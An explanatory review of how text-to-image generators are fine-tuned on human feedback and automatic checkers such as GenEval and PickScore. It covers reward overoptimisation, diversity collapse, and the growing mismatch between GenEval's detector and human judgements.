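GenEval uses an object detector to outline the objects in each picture. A program counts them and compares the centres of the outlines to check their positions. CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, identifies the colour of each object against a plain grey background. A picture passes only if every requested element is right, and the overall score is the average across the six groups. On 1,200 images, GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while annotators agreed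 with each other 88% of the time.

Other measures concern appearance. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs and doesn't use the prompts. Preference scores such as PickScore predict which of two pictures people would choose. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, such scores combine beauty, realism and accuracy in a single number, so a higher score doesn't show that a generator follows prompts better.

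### Good and bad pictures

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected feedback specifically on accuracy. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available generator, to make about 27,500 pictures from simple prompts about colours, counts and backgrounds. Labellers marked each picture as good if it matched its prompt and bad if it didn't.

The team trained a reward model to predict these labels with a score between 0 and 1. To make it sensitive to the wording, they also trained it to pick out the true prompt from a list of altered ones, such as "green dog" for a picture of a red dog. They then fine-tuned the generator by minimising

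loss = average of [−r(x, z) · log p(x | z)] + β · average of [−log p(x | z)]

Here z is a prompt, x a picture, r the reward and p the probability that the generator produces that picture. The first average covers the generator's own pictures and the second covers ordinary training pictures. The generator learns to imitate its own pictures in proportion to their reward, so one with a reward of 0.9 has three times the weight of one with 0.3, and one with a reward of zero has no effect. This method is closer to supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs than to reinforcement learning.

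Nine raters then compared pictures from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they thought each model's pictures matched the prompt better, for objects in the training data.

| Type of prompt | Original model's pictures labelled good | Fine-tuned better | Original better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70.4% | 58.9% | 10.0% | 31.1% |
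| Count | 34.4% | 69.4% | 11.7% | 18.9% |
| Background | 66.9% | 53.3% | 14.4% | 32.2% |

The fine-tuned model had its largest lead on counting, where the original model was weakest. These results are win rates, so they don't show how many pictures were right. But raters could easily check the count for a prompt such as "four dogs", so their preferences should track correctness much more closely than votes on a chatbot's factual claims do.

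The gains also carried over to objects that nobody had rated. Lee and colleagues kept bears, tigers, rabbits, roses and wolves out of the feedback data. On colour prompts with these objects, raters preferred the fine-tuned model 57.2% of the time, almost the same as for familiar objects. However, these were the same kinds of request with different objects, such as a green tiger instead of a green dog. For new kinds of request, such as an oil painting of a rabbit, the team shows sample pictures but reports no measured rate. Some pictures of unfamiliar objects still showed the wrong number of objects.

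### The cost in image quality

In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters judged that the fine-tuned model's image matched the prompt better. For image quality, the fine-tuned model won by that margin in 10% of comparisons and the original in 15%, which Lee and colleagues call a mild degradation. The average votes are less clear. On familiar objects, they favoured the fine-tuned model's image quality slightly for counts and backgrounds, and by a wider margin for colours.

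The trade-off was sharper in a comparison with best-of-n selection, in which the original model made 16 pictures per prompt and the team kept the four that the reward model scored highest. When the prompt asked for a number of unfamiliar objects, raters judged that the fine-tuned model matched it better 53% of the time and the selected pictures 27% of the time. For quality, they favoured the selected pictures 52% of the time and the fine-tuned model about 26% of the time.

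The choice of training data made a large difference to quality. A lower FID means the pictures look more like real photographs.

| Training data | Average reward | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 13.97 |
| Pictures rated by people | 0.69 | 26.59 |
| The same, plus unrated generated pictures | 0.79 | 21.02 |
| The same, plus ordinary training pictures | 0.79 | 16.76 |

Training on the rated pictures alone raised the reward but nearly doubled the FID. Adding both unrated generated pictures and ordinary training pictures removed most of the increase in FID and raised the reward further. The final model still sometimes oversaturated colours, duplicated objects or produced less varied pictures for the same prompt. The researchers suspect that oversaturated pictures had received good ratings in the training data, since labelers had judged mainly whether the picture matched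 the prompt.

### Marking faults, and transfer to another generator

A good or bad label doesn't identify what is wrong with a picture, so Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected more detailed feedback in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. Three people annotated each of 18,000 pictures, made mostly by versions of Stable Diffusion. They marked places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and places that didn't match the prompt. They also selected the words in the prompt that were missing from the picture or misrepresented in it, and scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

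The team trained a model to predict all these judgements. It predicted plausibility better than accuracy, meaning how well the image matches the prompt. Its scores correlated with annotators' scores at 0.69 for plausibility and 0.47 for accuracy, and it found only about a third of the words annotators had marked. Part of the difficulty is that annotators can easily mark an extra finger, but it's unclear where to mark a missing object.

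The researchers tested whether the feedback would also help Muse, a generator with a different design from Stable Diffusion. Muse made eight pictures for each of about 12,600 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers kept the picture with the highest predicted plausibility if it passed a fixed threshold, then fine-tuned Muse on the pictures they had kept. On 100 new prompts, six annotators rated the fine-tuned version's pictures more plausible than the original's in 52% of comparisons, less plausible in 17%, and about equal in the rest.

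Feedback on one family of generators therefore improved another, at least in plausibility. The annotators did not judge whether the pictures matched their prompts, so the result provides little evidence about accuracy. A picture of two lifelike cats would count as a success even if the prompt had asked for three. The baseline was also the original Muse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human feedback from that of extra training on Muse's own pictures. A version fine-tuned on randomly chosen pictures would have been a useful control.

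### When the reward rises and variety falls

Overoptimisation affects image generators as well as language models. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two effects: semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, where the images become too similar.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) reports a clear example of diversity collapse in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was trained to raise its PickScore. Without a KL penalty, the generator's pictures lost their variety, although automatic measures of image quality did not fall. A developer who checked only the reward and the quality of single pictures would have missed the problem, but users would notice it when they asked for several versions of a picture and got nearly the same one each time.

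A suitable KL penalty prevented the damage while letting the generator reach about the same reward, though training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stopping training early, whereas Gao and colleagues found the two roughly equivalent for text. The penalty also preserved variety in the images, although a stronger penalty had made text summaries less varied in Kirk and colleagues' study. Results about the penalty evidently don't transfer reliably from text to images.

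Overoptimisation can reduce accuracy too. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compares generators trained with several methods to about the same predicted beauty score. Two established methods produced pictures with saturated styles and sunlight. The paper's own method produced more varied pictures that better matched the colours, counts and locations in new prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park". This comparison relies on sample pictures, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size.

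### Automatic checkers as rewards

The largest recent gains in accuracy came from rewards that involve no human ratings. Liu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval's own checks. For counting, the reward is

r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

If a prompt asks for four cars, a picture with three gets a reward of 0.75. The generator makes a group of pictures for each prompt. The training method then subtracts the group's average reward from each picture's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four pictures show four, four, three and two cars. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which become about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training then makes the first two pictures more likely and the other two less likely.

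This requires some randomness, but the generator normally turns a given pattern of random noise into a picture by a fixed series of steps. Liu and colleagues therefore added noise at each step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same. They did something similar for written text, basing the reward on how many letters a program would have to change to correct the sign in the picture.

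| Training reward | Source of the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Object detector and colour model | GenEval score 63% → 95% |
| Accuracy of written text | Text-recognition program | Text accuracy 59% → 92% |
| PickScore | Model trained on people's choices between pictures | PickScore of 23.31 after training |

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the source of the PickScore figure, lists later methods that reach 97% on GenEval and 95% on written text. The first two rows measure accuracy, and the third measures preference.

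The GenEval gain is impressive, but the same checker produced both the reward and the final score. The researchers removed test prompts from the training set, including versions with the objects in a different order, but the remaining prompts used the same templates as the test. The result therefore shows that the generator learned to combine familiar elements in new ways, but it doesn't show that the generator would follow other kinds of instruction. On a more varied set of prompts, image quality stayed about the same and preference scores rose.

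### An ageing test

GenEval has also become less reliable as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had eight generators make pictures from GenEval's prompts and three people judge each picture. Selected results show a growing gap between the checker's judgements and people's.

| Generator | GenEval score | Share that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
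| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The object detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people, so it can miss a correct table in a newer generator's picture. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked incorrect and judged 190 of them correct, though GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge.

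This matters for training as well as testing. A generator rewarded by the checker might raise its score partly by drawing tables the way the detector expects. People's accuracy ratings for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were about seven points above its GenEval score. If the same was true of the Medium version, people would have rated its accuracy before training nearer 70% than 63%, and some of its apparent gain came from satisfying the detector. The two-point differences between recent methods are also much smaller than the checker's disagreement with people.

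Image generators have clearly become more accurate, as judged by people. The rise from 42.5% to 93.1% in the table is far larger than any likely error. But the generators differ in design and training data, so the rise isn't evidence that human feedback made them more accurate.

Image generators still often fail on harder prompts. Kamath and colleagues' new test has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, such as several coloured animals in a given arrangement. The best generator got every element right in only 35.8% of the prompts. Small error rates add up as prompts get longer. If a generator gets each element right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get 73% of three-element prompts completely right but only 35% of ten-element ones.

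### Preference scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to train generators on human preferences, and newer preference models such as *HPSv3* (2025) have joined PickScore. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) separates GenEval and text-recognition rewards from human-preference scores. Its experiments usually omit the KL penalty because it slows training, but GenEval required it.

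A common check is to train on one preference score and test with others. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) does this on 400 new prompts and reports GenEval scores separately. This helps against faults specific to one reward model, but is less effective against preferences that all the models learned from people, such as a liking for vivid colours.

A preference score may reveal little about particular faults. In Liang and colleagues' data, PickScore correlated at 0.35 with annotators' scores for match to the prompt but at only 0.01 with their scores for plausibility. These figures partly understate PickScore's value, because it learned to compare pictures made from the same prompt, while the correlations cover many prompts. Still, it would be a poor substitute for asking people whether a picture is accurate.

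Some newer evaluation models avoid this mixture by scoring accuracy and quality separately. *DynEval* (2026) describes one trained on 250,000 samples without human annotations. The model's scores closely follow human ratings in the paper's examples. If such models prove reliable, developers may use human ratings more to check them than to train image generators directly.

### Repeated rounds of human feedback

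Most of these experiments used one batch of human judgements. Lee and colleagues describe their three steps as a cycle to repeat, but their results come from a single pass. Liu and colleagues call their training "online" because the generator keeps making new pictures, but a fixed reward model or checker scores them. Anthropic's online training of its chat assistant, by contrast, used new human judgements each week.

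*Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes a repeated cycle of human feedback for a Chinese and English image generator. The developers trained separate reward models for match to the prompt, beauty and the text shown in images, then trained the generator to score well on them. They used annotators' judgements of the improved generator's pictures to train a new reward model that was better at recognising bad cases, then repeated the process. They say this raised the limit on performance, and their charts show all the rewards rising steadily. But these are the rewards used in training, and the account of the cycle gives no accuracy score for each round.

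*HERO* (2024) also collects fresh feedback during training. A person selects the good pictures from a batch and picks the best one, and the generator learns from these choices before making more. But the aim is to fit the generator to a single prompt from the user. Success would show that repeated feedback can teach a generator to fulfil one request, not that it becomes more accurate in general.

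None of these studies tracks accuracy on a fixed, varied set of prompts through several rounds of new human judgements. Such a study would be easier to run for images than for chat, because raters can check most elements of a simple prompt by looking. Researchers could use Kamath and colleagues' prompts, have people check each element after every round, and compare the results with those of a second generator that keeps training on the first round's feedback.
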